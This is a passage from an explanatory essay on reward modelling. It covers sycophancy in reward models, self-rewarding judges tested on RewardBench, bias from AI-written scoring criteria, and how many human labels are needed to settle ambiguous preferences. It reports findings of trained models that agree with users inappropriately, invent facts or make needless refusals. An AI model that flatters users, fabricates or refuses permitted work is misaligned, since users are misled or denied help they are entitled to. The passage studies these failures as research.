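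The differences between datasets also suggest that how people are asked matters. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. But the conversations differ too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the content.

### Can pretrained knowledge settle the matter?

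A reward model is often built on a language model whose pretraining data includes many texts that criticize padding and praise accuracy. This pretraining could make the prior odds P(Q)/P(L) in the Bayesian formula strongly favor quality. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only when the learner has no further information about how the source and target are related.

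Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that a sycophantic reward model can still distinguish truth from agreement to some extent. They made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic without retraining it, by starting each conversation with a short dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers. When they used it this way to choose the best of many responses, the chosen responses were consistently less sycophantic. However, the reward model needed an instruction to give truth more weight, and a person supplied it, so the method adds a small amount of human judgement.

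Reward models built on different pretrained models can resolve the same ambiguity differently. In Wang, Du and colleagues' study, the Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models learned opposite faults from the same pool of comparisons, with one encouraging invented facts and the other needless refusals. At most one of these preferences can match what people wanted, and probably neither does.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can become a good judge mainly through its own rewards. The model is both policy and judge, and it learns from problems with checkable answers, existing preference comparisons, and open-ended prompts for which it scores its own responses. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when training starts from Qwen2.5-7B.

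| Training | RewardBench average | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.2% | 46.6% |
| Checkable problems and self-scored prompts | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Checkable problems and preference data | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Preference data and self-scored prompts | 84.7% | 71.7% |

Without preference data, the model's accuracy on difficult chat questions stayed close to chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards are insufficient, at least when training starts from a base model. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 78.5% without any of their training, so a model that has already learned from preferences may be accurate enough to improve further on its own.

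The experiment also doesn't show that preference labels must come from people, since some of the labels came from other AI models. But AI judges can introduce a preference for agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small policy with AI-written scoring criteria that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so typical criteria may do less harm.

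### How few labels would be enough?

Deciding between two known preferences takes few labels if people compare the right pairs. Suppose each label compares a good short answer with a bad long one, and people choose the answer they really prefer 75% of the time. A majority vote of 9 independent labels identifies the right preference 95% of the time, and a majority vote of 19 does so 99% of the time. At the *AlpacaFarm* price, 19 labels would cost about $6. If people chose their preferred answer only 55% of the time, reaching 95% would take about 270 labels, which would cost about $80.

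This calculation assumes that the developer already knows which preferences to compare. A developer who doesn't could use adversarial search to find the answers on which the two reward models disagree most, and ask people to judge them rather than treat the second model as correct. A few dozen of these labels might be more useful than thousands on ordinary pairs, though the adaptation experiments described earlier didn't test this.

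The reward model also has to learn from the new labels. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues study how to combine a few target labels with many source labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates a bound on the resulting error. Giving the target labels more weight shrinks the bound's term for the mismatch between source and target, but the term for sampling error grows when a few labels carry much of the weight.

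When 20 of 1,020 labels are target labels, raising their share of the total weight from 2% to 50% roughly halves the mismatch term but makes the sampling term 3.6 times as large. The best weight therefore depends on how much the source and target distributions differ. With enough target labels, ignoring the source labels entirely is best.

More labels make the problem worse if labelers tend to choose the wrong answer. If they choose the long bad answer 60% of the time, the majority of 19 labels is wrong 81% of the time, and the majority of 199 labels is wrong 99.8% of the time. The developer then needs better judgements, for example from people who have time to check the facts, before collecting more labels.
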